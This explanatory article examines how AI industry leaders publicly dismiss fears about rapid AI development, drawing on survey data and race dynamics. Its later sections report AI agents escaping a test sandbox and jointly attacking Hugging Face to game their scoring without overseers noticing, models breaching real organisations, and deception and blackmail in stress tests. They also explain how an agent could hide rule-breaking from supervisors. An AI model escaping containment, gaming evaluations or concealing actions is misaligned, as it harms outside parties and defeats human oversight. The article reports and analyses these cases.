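# AI company leaders' public dismissals of concern about rapid AI development

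## What counts as dismissing a concern about AI, and who is speaking

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the heads of companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), supply its chips or finance it have argued in public about its dangers. Some warn that AI could put large numbers of people out of work or slip out of human control. Others say these fears are mistaken, exaggerated or themselves harmful. Their views matter because many of them also decide how fast to build AI, and because governments listen to them. Axios (2026) described Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, as influential with the Trump administration, and reported that he wanted Washington to stop letting "science fiction" about AI influence policy.

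A dismissal is a public statement that a concern about AI is false, remote, already handled, outweighed or raised in bad faith. Calling a statement a dismissal does not imply that it is right or wrong. Some fears about AI may well be baseless, and a leader is right to dismiss those.

By the end of 2026, the leaders disagreed widely about restricting AI development. On 30 November, Dario Amodei of the AI developer Anthropic called for the US government to have the power to temporarily halt the development of advanced systems, as The Business Times reported in *‘Beyond our control’*. Hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In September, Huang and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had spoken against a slowdown.

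### The concerns

The four most common concerns are job loss, misuse, loss of control and concentration of power. Job loss is the most familiar. Amodei said in 2025 that AI could wipe out about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says relentless negativity around AI is hurting society* reports that forecast alongside Huang's reply that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. Misuse means people using AI to do harm, for instance through propaganda or cyberattacks. Loss of control means an AI system acting against the wishes of the people who run it. The most extreme form of both misuse and loss of control is catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Concentration of power is the worry that a few companies or governments will hold a technology nobody else can match.

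A leader can reject one of these concerns and raise another, as Zuckerberg did in 2026. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that his August essay argued against concentrating the power of advanced AI in a handful of companies, institutions or governments. A month later he rejected the coordinated slowdown that Amodei wanted for safety. Calling Zuckerberg dismissive without naming the concern therefore tells a reader very little.

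### The speakers and what they sell

| Type of speaker | Examples | Source of income | Likely effect of slower AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | OpenAI (Sam Altman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis), xAI (Elon Musk) | Access to the most capable general-purpose models | Later products, though a company in the lead may keep its lead if rivals slow too |
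| Chip supplier | Nvidia (Jensen Huang), Cerebras (Andrew Feldman) | Processors for training and running models | Fewer orders, from many customers at once |
| Large platform | Microsoft (Satya Nadella), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) | Software, cloud computing or advertising, with AI built in | Later AI features, with the older business intact |
| Investor | Andreessen Horowitz (Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz) | Stakes in start-ups that gain value as the start-ups grow | Lower or later returns |

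The types overlap. Meta earns its money from advertising but also trains frontier models, so Zuckerberg speaks as both a platform owner and a developer. Huang's position is simpler, since Nvidia sells to competing developers and profits no matter which of them wins. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang criticises the 'AI 'doomer narrative'* points out that Nvidia gains if the whole world adopts AI. A frontier developer's interest is harder to determine. Strict rules would burden it, but they might burden smaller rivals more, and critics suspect some developers of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest firms shape rules to serve themselves.

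Knowing what a speaker sells helps a reader see where bias might enter, but it doesn't show whether the speaker is right. Someone who has spent decades designing AI chips, for example, may know a lot about the AI systems that run on them.

### Five kinds of dismissal

The bluntest kind of dismissal is to say that the harm isn't real. Huang told Axios in July 2026 that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense". This is a factual claim, so evidence about what AI systems can do counts for or against it.

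A leader can also grant that a harm is possible but say that it is far off. In 2024, Zuckerberg told an interviewer that he did not think the systems Meta and its rivals would build over the next twelve months came "in the ballpark of those types of risks", meaning existential risks. Such a claim covers only a limited period, so even if Zuckerberg was right about those twelve months, his remark is no guide to the systems of 2026.

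Other speakers accept that the harm could happen, perhaps soon, but trust engineers, customers or courts to prevent it. In a post of 15 September 2026, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*, Zuckerberg wrote that AI developers "have a strong natural incentive to make their models more aligned". Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. He reasoned that people won't use an agent that doesn't do what they ask.

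A fourth reply is that slowing down does more harm than it prevents. Zuckerberg wrote in an August essay, quoted in Italian in Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg*, that any policy that slows the release of American models, even by a month, could seriously damage US leadership and let foreign models pull ahead. Huang put the premise more briefly in a written statement to Congress, quoted by the Los Angeles Times in *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (2026): "America must win the global AI competition". Proof that AI is dangerous does not by itself refute this reply, because the speaker is comparing two dangers. A critic has to show that going fast is more dangerous, or that slowing down would do less harm than the speaker claims.

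The last kind of dismissal targets the person giving the warning. The title of Hong (2026), *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, comes from Huang's remark about AI leaders who spread what he called doomsday narratives. Someone who profits from alarm can still have good reason to be alarmed, so a speaker's motive doesn't settle whether the warning is true. Huang's account of the motive has also changed. In January 2026, according to TechSpot, he called the intentions of company heads who ask for regulation "deeply conflicted". Ma (2026) reported that around the start of May, Huang said people who warn of an AI apocalypse are trying to be helpful but that their predictions will backfire. By September, he was saying that AI leaders who spread such narratives must have ulterior reasons.

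Leaders often use several of these replies together, and the replies do not always contradict each other. At a Salesforce conference in September 2026, Huang treated safety as an engineering problem and said that companies should release products only if they are confident the products are safe, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A person can hold that view of faulty products and still think extinction is a fantasy. But a speaker who responds to a question about extinction with an answer about faulty products has not addressed the question.

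### Remarks that dismiss only in part

A short quotation can misrepresent which side a leader is on. In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that "Stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable," citing the need to stay ahead of China. Taken alone, the sentence would seem consistent with Huang's statement to Congress. But the Los Angeles Times also quoted Amodei's view that, at such a dangerous stage, steering well is not enough and it is also necessary to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". Amodei dismisses a halt but asks for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

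In January 2026, on the podcast No Priors, Huang complained of the damage done by a "doomer narrative" ("doomer" is a mostly derogatory name for someone who thinks AI may cause catastrophe). But he also made concessions, so it would be inaccurate to report the interview as a flat denial. PC Gamer noted his admission that "a lot of very sensible things are being said" by the people he was criticising, and TechSpot noted his remark that it is "too simplistic" to dismiss either side entirely. These concessions commit him to little, because he named no particular danger in either.

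### Race dynamics

Much of the disagreement about speed rests on race dynamics, in which each developer's fear of falling behind pushes all of them to move faster or spend less on safety. Suppose two companies are three months apart, and the leading one thinks its new model needs six more weeks of safety testing. If it waits alone, it loses about half its lead, and the public may be no safer, because the rival can release an equally risky model in the meantime. So the leader cuts the testing to two weeks, and the rival, reasoning the same way, cuts its own. This can happen even if neither company is reckless, and each might have accepted the full six weeks if it had been sure the other would do the same.

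Amodei described nearly this situation when he announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. The Business Times quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race whose US leaders are "rarely more than a few months apart". Zuckerberg does not accept that a company has to wait for its rivals. He wrote that Meta held back its Muse model for several months and "didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would", according to Hindustan Times. If a company can pause for months on its own and lose little, the pressure is weaker than Amodei suggests. But one delay at one company is weak evidence of that, and how much Meta lost by waiting would have depended on how far ahead or behind it was at the time.

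AI company leaders who warn about rapid development see competition as a reason for common rules, since rules that bind every company remove the disadvantage of being careful. Leaders who reject a slowdown focus instead on competition between countries, where an American rule does not bind a Chinese company.

### The two statements of 2023

Two documents from the spring of 2023 set out the positions that leaders have argued over since. The first was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to human existence. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, with a government moratorium if the companies would not act quickly. During the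 pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols under outside audit. The letter raises all four concerns. It warns of propaganda, the automation of jobs and loss of control of civilization, and it objects to leaving decisions about these risks to "unelected tech leaders".

The request was narrower than the word "pause" suggests. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not mean a ban on AI research in general or on systems already on the market.

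Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories to the letter on 29 March, among them Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. By 5 May the Future of Life Institute had 27,565 signatures. Its list of prominent names includes no chief executive of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta or Nvidia. The list is only a sample, so a missing name is weak evidence that someone didn't sign, but the organisers would hardly have left out Altman or Huang had either signed. Altman criticised the letter, which he thought lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and the companies did not pause.

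On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published the second document, a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, the heads of three frontier developers, signed. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and Microsoft's founder Bill Gates. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that executives of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed and that "leaders from Meta have not signed". The names under the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* include Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, but not its chief executive, Satya Nadella, or Huang.

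Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the one-sentence May statement but not the letter that would have stopped their next large training runs. An economist would call the statement cheap talk, because signing it required no sacrifice and committed them to nothing. They may still have meant it. Someone can believe that AI might kill everyone and also that a six-month pause would achieve nothing, and Amodei takes roughly that view of pauses in his 2026 essay.

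Company leaders' positions have changed since then, though less at Meta and Nvidia than elsewhere. In September 2026 Punto Informatico listed Amodei, Altman, Musk, Nadella and Hassabis among those who favoured slowing development until developers had solved its safety problems, with Zuckerberg and Huang against. Altman, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang and Google's Sundar Pichai signed an accord with President Trump the same month, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. The accord provides for internal and external auditors and is voluntary, which may be why people who disagreed about a slowdown all signed it.

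### What each kind of evidence can show

A quotation shows what someone said, to whom and when. It is poor evidence of what they believe, because most interview remarks don't commit the speaker to anything and a chief executive may choose different words for investors, customers and senators.

Securities filings and private messages are better evidence of what leaders believe than their public remarks are. A company that misleads investors in a filing can face lawsuits, so its lawyers have reason to disclose dangers that its chief executive dismisses on a podcast. But lawyers also list remote dangers as a precaution, so a risk factor in a filing doesn't prove that the company's leaders are worried about it. Private messages have a smaller audience, but outsiders mostly see the ones that litigants or leakers choose to release, and some no longer exist. Huang told two House committees on 1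 December 2026 that he had regularly deleted his correspondence on messaging apps, including messages with the president, according to WXXI News in *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). He testified under oath for nearly 12 hours. Witnesses have strong reason not to lie under oath, but they may still fail to remember, and the committee chairman Brian Mast said that the answers he heard most often were "I do not recall" and "I don't know". The hearing concerned Chinese access to Nvidia's chips, so it is better evidence of Huang's candour than of his views on catastrophe.

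A company's conduct is better evidence of its priorities than an essay, because conduct can give competitors an advantage. Meta's delay of Muse and Anthropic's delay of pretraining both gave competitors time they could exploit. But companies also delay products that aren't ready, and in both cases the explanation came from the company's own chief executive.

Experiments can test whether a dismissal changes people's minds. A researcher can show a leader's statement to a randomly chosen half of a group, ask everyone the same questions, and attribute the average difference between the two halves' answers to the statement. The result holds for those respondents shortly after reading, and a senator or a rival chief executive may react quite differently. Nobody can run that experiment on the industry itself, so theorists build mathematical models of competing developers and work out how each would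 respond if a leader's words made the danger look smaller. These models show possible effects, which are only as believable as the assumptions about what the developers want and what they know about each other.

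## The claim that AI catastrophe is fiction or far away

### The statements from 2015 to 2026

Public denials of AI catastrophe predate ChatGPT. In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, told an Nvidia conference that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. According to The Register's report of the talk, he conceded that killer robots might exist in the far future. Ng's point was that the problem was too distant for anyone to do useful work on it.

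Zuckerberg was harsher in July 2017, when a viewer of his live video brought up Elon Musk's warnings. He replied that people who spread doomsday scenarios were being "pretty irresponsible". He reasoned that AI would prevent car crashes and help doctors diagnose disease, so more people would die if it were held back. He also granted that developers need to be careful about what they build. Musk answered on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited.

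In June 2023, soon after the one-sentence statement on extinction, Nadella told WIRED that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. Nadella expected it to bring abundance to eight billion people. But he said in the same interview that all bets would be off if AI turned out to be humanity's last invention, which is the possibility the statement's signatories had in mind. By September 2026 he was among those who favoured slowing down.

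In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", arguing that software isn't alive and so has no goals of its own. He did accept that criminals and hostile states would use AI to do harm.

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025, has argued on technical grounds that AI catastrophe is unlikely or far away. In June 2023 he told the BBC that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". That October he told the Financial Times that the debate was premature until somebody had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. In 2024 he put the chance of catastrophe below 0.01% and said it was less likely than an asteroid wiping us out.

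Huang's three best-known denials all date from 2026, but they differ in what he was denying. On No Priors in January he also complained of a "science fiction narrative", and TechSpot quotes him as saying that it didn't help people, the industry, society or governments. That complaint is about the narrative's effects, and someone could make it even if the narrative were true. In July, according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, he called both the loss of half of American jobs and the end of humanity "complete nonsense". He was denying that AI is "going to be" the end of humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do predict in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence will end humanity if anyone builds it. Most people who warn of extinction instead estimate its probability, and denying that extinction is certain doesn't answer an estimate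 of 10%.

CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026) reports a September interview in which Huang said there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending, but he had just named the year 2030. Hong notes that he also called concerns about AI safety legitimate. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says there’s ‘0% chance’ that world will end in 2030* reported him as saying that AI poses no extinction risk, which is broader than the words it quotes. The date echoes a warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Huang responded as if the claim were that it would. In another interview, Huang declined to answer directly when the host raised Musk's estimate of a 20% chance that AI destroys humanity, according to TechSpot.

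### Whether a machine needs a wish to dominate

LeCun and Andreessen both think that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with ambition. They say humans evolved to want power because our ancestors competed for food, status and mates, and those who didn't care about winning left fewer descendants, whereas computer programs didn't evolve this way. Even in people, intelligence and ambition often don't go together, and LeCun told the Financial Times that if they always did, Einstein would have been rich and powerful. On this view, a machine would try to dominate us only if somebody built it to, and engineers have little reason to do that.

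The usual reply is that all of this is true but doesn't matter. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that a system with almost any goal has reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both help it reach the goal. For example, an agent whose only task is to score highly on a test has a reason to get more computing power, because that would help. If it can predict that its supervisors will end any run that breaks the rules, it also has a reason to hide its rule-breaking. It doesn't need to hate its supervisors, want to rule them or be alive to do this, just as a chess program doesn't need to be alive to steer the game towards checkmate.

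A defender of LeCun can answer that Omohundro was describing a system that pursues one goal without limit. Developers train today's models on many things, including stopping when a person tells them to, and a model may learn the limits along with the task. LeCun also wants designers to build limits into a system's objectives. The disagreement depends on whether developers can reliably produce agents that keep to their limits even when breaking them would help with the task. In 2026, people observed how agents behaved in such situations.

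### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment, but they got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that roughly 700 had joined the attack, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test and to game the scoring. The OpenAI researchers running the test didn't know about the breach as it happened, according to Insider.gr's *Θα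 πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, which cites a Bloomberg article.

Other developers soon disclosed similar cases. Anthropic said on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

In his July interview with Axios, Huang urged policymakers not to restrict AI on the basis of scenarios that have not materialised. One part of the feared scenario has now materialised, because hundreds of agents worked together to attack an outside company, Hugging Face, without authorisation, and the people in charge didn't notice. Unsanctioned action by AI is no longer confined to fiction. The breach also counts against Andreessen's view that software without a life of its own can't have dangerous goals. The agents broke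 in to get a test score, much as Omohundro's argument would lead one to expect, and the effect on Hugging Face did not depend on whether they "wanted" the score in any deeper sense.

The breach is much weaker evidence about extinction. OpenAI had set these agents to practise hacking, so they were more likely to break into something than an agent that books flights. They were trying to beat a test, not to seize lasting power. OpenAI disclosed the breach before the end of the month, so people had not permanently lost control. Extinction would require agents that could keep causing harm despite determined human resistance, and nothing in July came close to that.

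Anthropic's researchers have seen models deceive people in stress tests and resort to blackmail in simulated settings. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* points out that such controlled tests don't show that today's systems can escape into the real world. That objection doesn't apply to the Hugging Face breach, which involved a real company.

### Whether language models lead to human-level AI

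LeCun also argues that the large language models behind the leading AI products lack a "world model", an internal grasp of cause and effect that would let a system foresee the results of its actions. These models learn mainly by predicting text, and at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 he said that they had succeeded "because language is easy". According to Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, he reasoned that language models can pass the bar exam and write code, but nobody has a domestic robot or a car that can drive itself anywhere. He said he couldn't imagine anyone building agents without a world model.

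LeCun has a commercial interest in this view, since his new company, AMI Labs, is trying to build world models from video. But he already held it at Meta, where he says it made him unpopular.

If LeCun is right, no amount of spending on language models alone will produce superintelligence, and the worst dangers cannot arise until someone invents a different approach. Hassabis partly agreed at Davos, saying that today's systems were "nowhere near" AGI and that reaching it might take one or two more breakthroughs. He also gave a 50% chance of AGI within the decade. A person can accept LeCun's objection and still expect AGI fairly soon, because he objects to a method and companies can change their methods.

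LeCun's own research could bring the danger closer. A machine that foresees the results of its actions and picks those that best serve its objective would be more capable than a language model. Omohundro's argument also applies most directly to this kind of machine. LeCun's optimism therefore depends on his other claim, that designers can build in limits that hold.

Events later in 2026 count against the stronger version of his argument. Six months after he said he couldn't imagine agents that lacked foresight, hundreds of OpenAI's agents were coordinating a cyberattack. Either these systems have some ability to predict consequences, or agents can do considerable damage without much of it. The attack is little evidence about robots, though, and LeCun could fairly reply that hacking takes place in text and code, where he already thought language models were strong.

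Hassabis said that AI systems had begun to tackle unproved mathematical conjectures, but that coming up with breakthrough conjectures of their own would be "much harder". In October OpenAI released *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), together with 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to The Next Web, OpenAI cautioned that results without a machine-checked proof could contain errors. If most of the results hold up, they are striking progress on proving conjectures, which Hassabis thought easier than coming up with them.

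### How far away the danger is

Ng's comparison with Mars was reasonable for its time. In 2015 nobody knew what an advanced AI system would look like, and safety measures for an imaginary design might have been useless for the real one. Researchers' time is also limited, and work on killer robots left less of it for the faults of systems already in use.

The comparison is weaker on how much warning people would get. A Martian colony would fill up over generations, and everyone would see the crowding coming. AI might improve faster than people can prepare for it, especially if AI systems begin building better ones. And if it takes 20 years to learn how to control superintelligence, a danger 20 years away is already urgent.

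AI researchers now expect advanced AI much sooner than they did when Ng made his comments. AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed them since 2016, asks when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers' combined answer was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023, and 2042 in late 2024. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years.

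These dates are uncertain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a "moving horizon" bias, in which forecasters place AGI roughly 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they make the forecast, although the evidence comes from a limited dataset. The bias can't explain the whole change, because the latest answer of 18 years falls inside that range but the 2016 answer of 45 years does not. The wording of the question has an even larger effect. When AI Impacts asked when machines could automate every occupation, a question that sounds nearly the same, the 50% date was 2098.

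Measurements of what AI systems can do are better evidence than forecasts. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on mostly software tasks, then worked out how long a task could take a person before AI systems failed at it half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about 50 minutes by early 2025. Software tasks with a clear right answer suit AI systems, so the figure overstates how well they cope with messier work. But since then OpenAI's agents have carried out the July attack and the company's unreleased model has written hundreds of mathematical papers, so capable AI no longer looks as distant as it did.

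Superintelligence could still be far off. According to Financial Express, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that internal results had made him more confident that progress could extend into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, is more sceptical. He accepts that a system called the Darwin Gödel Machine can propose and test changes to itself, including some that make it better at changing itself, but says such results don't by themselves demonstrate that general intelligence will keep accelerating without outside help. Nobody has shown that it won't, either. A leader who calls the danger distant now is predicting that something will slow progress, rather than describing the state of the field, as a leader saying the same thing in 2015 was.

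### Forecasts without data

Andreessen also attacked the warnings as unscientific. He asked what the testable hypothesis was and what evidence would count against it. Huang told CBS News in September that predictions of humanity's destruction within a few years were irresponsible and not based on science.

This complaint has some merit. Insurers can price fire cover using records of many houses, but there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to estimate the risk of extinction. Survival wouldn't prove a 10% estimate wrong either, since that estimate implies a 90% chance of survival. According to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable, but also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

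A lack of data does not justify putting the risk at zero, though. Zero is also a forecast made without data, and it is a stronger claim than 10%. Under the ordinary rules of probability, someone who starts at exactly zero can never revise that figure, because new evidence works by multiplying it, and zero times anything is zero. Huang was speaking in a television interview and may have meant only "extremely unlikely", but that would also be an estimate made without data.

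Before the first nuclear test in 1945, Manhattan Project physicists considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They had no earlier nuclear explosions to learn from, but they used a theory of nuclear reactions to calculate that the fire would die out. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a trained system will behave, so they can't do a similar calculation to confirm or rule out a catastrophe.

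But parts of the argument for catastrophe are testable. Safety researchers had long predicted that capable agents would sometimes break rules to get a better score, and in July hundreds of agents did so. Anyone who shares Andreessen's respect for testable claims should become somewhat more worried after a result like that. It would be fair to ask them what further result would change their mind.

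### Huang's zero and the researchers' estimates

AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey in September 2026, the month of Huang's remark. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the main question from the 2023 round, which asked researchers how likely they thought it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave people powerless in an equally lasting and serious way. The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the latest round, where the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, each put to different respondents, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%, according to Portfolio.

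These numbers don't directly contradict Huang's zero, because his remark covered the years to 2030 and the survey question had no end date. A researcher who puts the total risk at 10%, and thinks a twentieth of it falls before the end of 2030, would put the risk for Huang's period at 0.5%. Many people would call that zero in conversation, but a government would not ignore a 1-in-200 chance of losing its whole population. The survey more plainly contradicts Huang's July remark, in which he called the end of humanity nonsense and gave no date.

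The surveyed researchers disagreed widely. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them gave 1% or less while another quarter gave 25% or more, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything. Some researchers at the low end may hold views close to Huang's.

The sample may also not represent the field well. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. Self-selection can have a large effect. At the Harvard event that *Views on AI Existential Risk* describes, people who chose to attend a discussion of AI risk gave a median answer of about 50% before it began. Emailing a broad list of researchers should produce less bias than that. Even if every researcher who didn't reply thought the risk was zero, about 760 published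 AI researchers would still disagree with a flat denial and put the risk at 10% or more.

The sample may also include too few of the people who know most about the newest systems. According to the survey report, researchers at frontier developers are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, long before the breach of Hugging Face.

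Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the 2023 round of the survey framed the question. Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. That is a sizeable effect, but even the lowest figure is more than a third. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader argued that people had underestimated its reliability because they misunderstood its method.

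Other surveys can look more alarming or more reassuring than they are. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have a more than 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030, assuming business as usual. The contrast with Huang's zero is weaker than it looks, because the examples of catastrophe included a financial loss of over $100 billion, which a bad enough cyberattack might cause without killing anyone. In a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio, but a person can think extinction 10% likely and still worry more about something that is already happening. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% said AI's help in spreading false information warranted substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals.

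Some people who work on the most advanced systems see a high chance of catastrophe within a short period. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. This was his personal view, and he rated the risk from current models as low. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10%, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50%. SMARTmania reported that Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative, with safety staff overrepresented. Their jobs give them close knowledge of the systems, but no one has a track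 record in forecasting extinction.

Researchers who take the danger seriously don't necessarily want to slow down. In late 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Opinion may have shifted since. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November on a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. But the newer survey was about frontier systems specifically, so the results may differ partly because of the question as well as the events of 2026.

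## The claim that markets, engineers and existing law are enough

Some leaders accept that AI systems can be unsafe but oppose an industry-wide slowdown or new laws. They expect each company to make its own products safe, because customers will abandon bad products, engineers can fix faults and courts will punish companies that cause harm. Someone can hold this view and still take the breach of Hugging Face seriously, so the disagreement is about whether customers, engineers and courts would miss some of the danger.

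### What the leaders accept and reject

Zuckerberg gave the fullest version of the argument in his post of 15 September 2026, which ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reprints. He argued that people won't use agents that disobey them and predicted that "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind." He added that AI developers "face significant liability if their models cause harm". He also recommended that developers bring in independent evaluators and devote most of their computing power to serving people rather than to racing towards recursive self-improvement. He said Meta was already doing both and that other developers could simply do the same.

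On the same day, at Salesforce's annual Dreamforce conference, Huang said that a company should pause if it notices that its product isn't safe, but that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He called the supposed conflict between speed and safe products "a false choice". He also said that no new laws were needed (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). Three days later he told CBS News that existing American laws on product liability and unauthorised entry were sufficient, and that the government should "apply that first".

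Huang has also said things that Amodei might have said. In August he thought AI developers should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). In late September he told the journalist Ezra Klein that developers who can't control their models shouldn't release them, and he supported the use of auditors (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*). Hong quotes him as saying, "We should go as fast as we can, but not faster than we should." Almost nobody would disagree with that. The dispute is over who decides how fast is too fast. Huang leaves the decision to each company, while Amodei wants companies and governments to coordinate.

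Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip maker Cerebras, was more open to regulation at the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in October. "We have to regulate it reasonably," he said (Mullick, 2026, *Cerebras CEO pushes back on AI doomsday fears*). He granted that any powerful technology raises the question of what bad people will do with it, but complained that the public hears too much about danger and too little about benefits, such as making cancer far more treatable. Cerebras sells chips to OpenAI, so it gains if people are less afraid of AI. Feldman's point is still a fair reason to worry about delay, but it isn't evidence that companies will take enough care. A cancer patient has good reason to want both fast AI research and somebody to test an agent before it gets into the hospital's computers.

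### Whether speed and safety conflict

Huang argued at Dreamforce that people can control AI systems because people build them, according to ETV Bharat. But people also built the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Engineers write the procedure that trains a model, but they don't write the model's behaviour line by line, so it can surprise them. Huang may still be right that better engineering will solve the problem, but that wouldn't make rules unnecessary. Aircraft safety is also an engineering problem, but a new airliner needs a government certificate before it carries passengers, partly because its manufacturer makes money by finishing early.

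Speed and safety sometimes go together. An agent that misreads its instructions wastes its user's time, so fixing the fault makes the product both safer and better. But some safety work takes months in which the company could have been selling the product, as Zuckerberg's own example shows. Muse is an AI agent that can send emails, make payments and book travel for its user. Meta delayed the launch in April to improve security, its vice president of AI products, Vishal Shah, told Reuters (BOL News, *Meta launches AI agent that can send emails, make payments*). It released Muse in September.

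The delay supports Zuckerberg's claim that a company can hold back a product without waiting for its rivals. It is a weaker answer to Amodei, who asked for slower growth in what AI models can do. Meta held back one product, and during the delay it released a family of models, Muse Glimmer, in August. Muse also handles its users' messages and money, which gave Meta an unusually strong commercial reason to work on security. The delay is therefore weak evidence of how Meta would handle a danger its customers would never notice.

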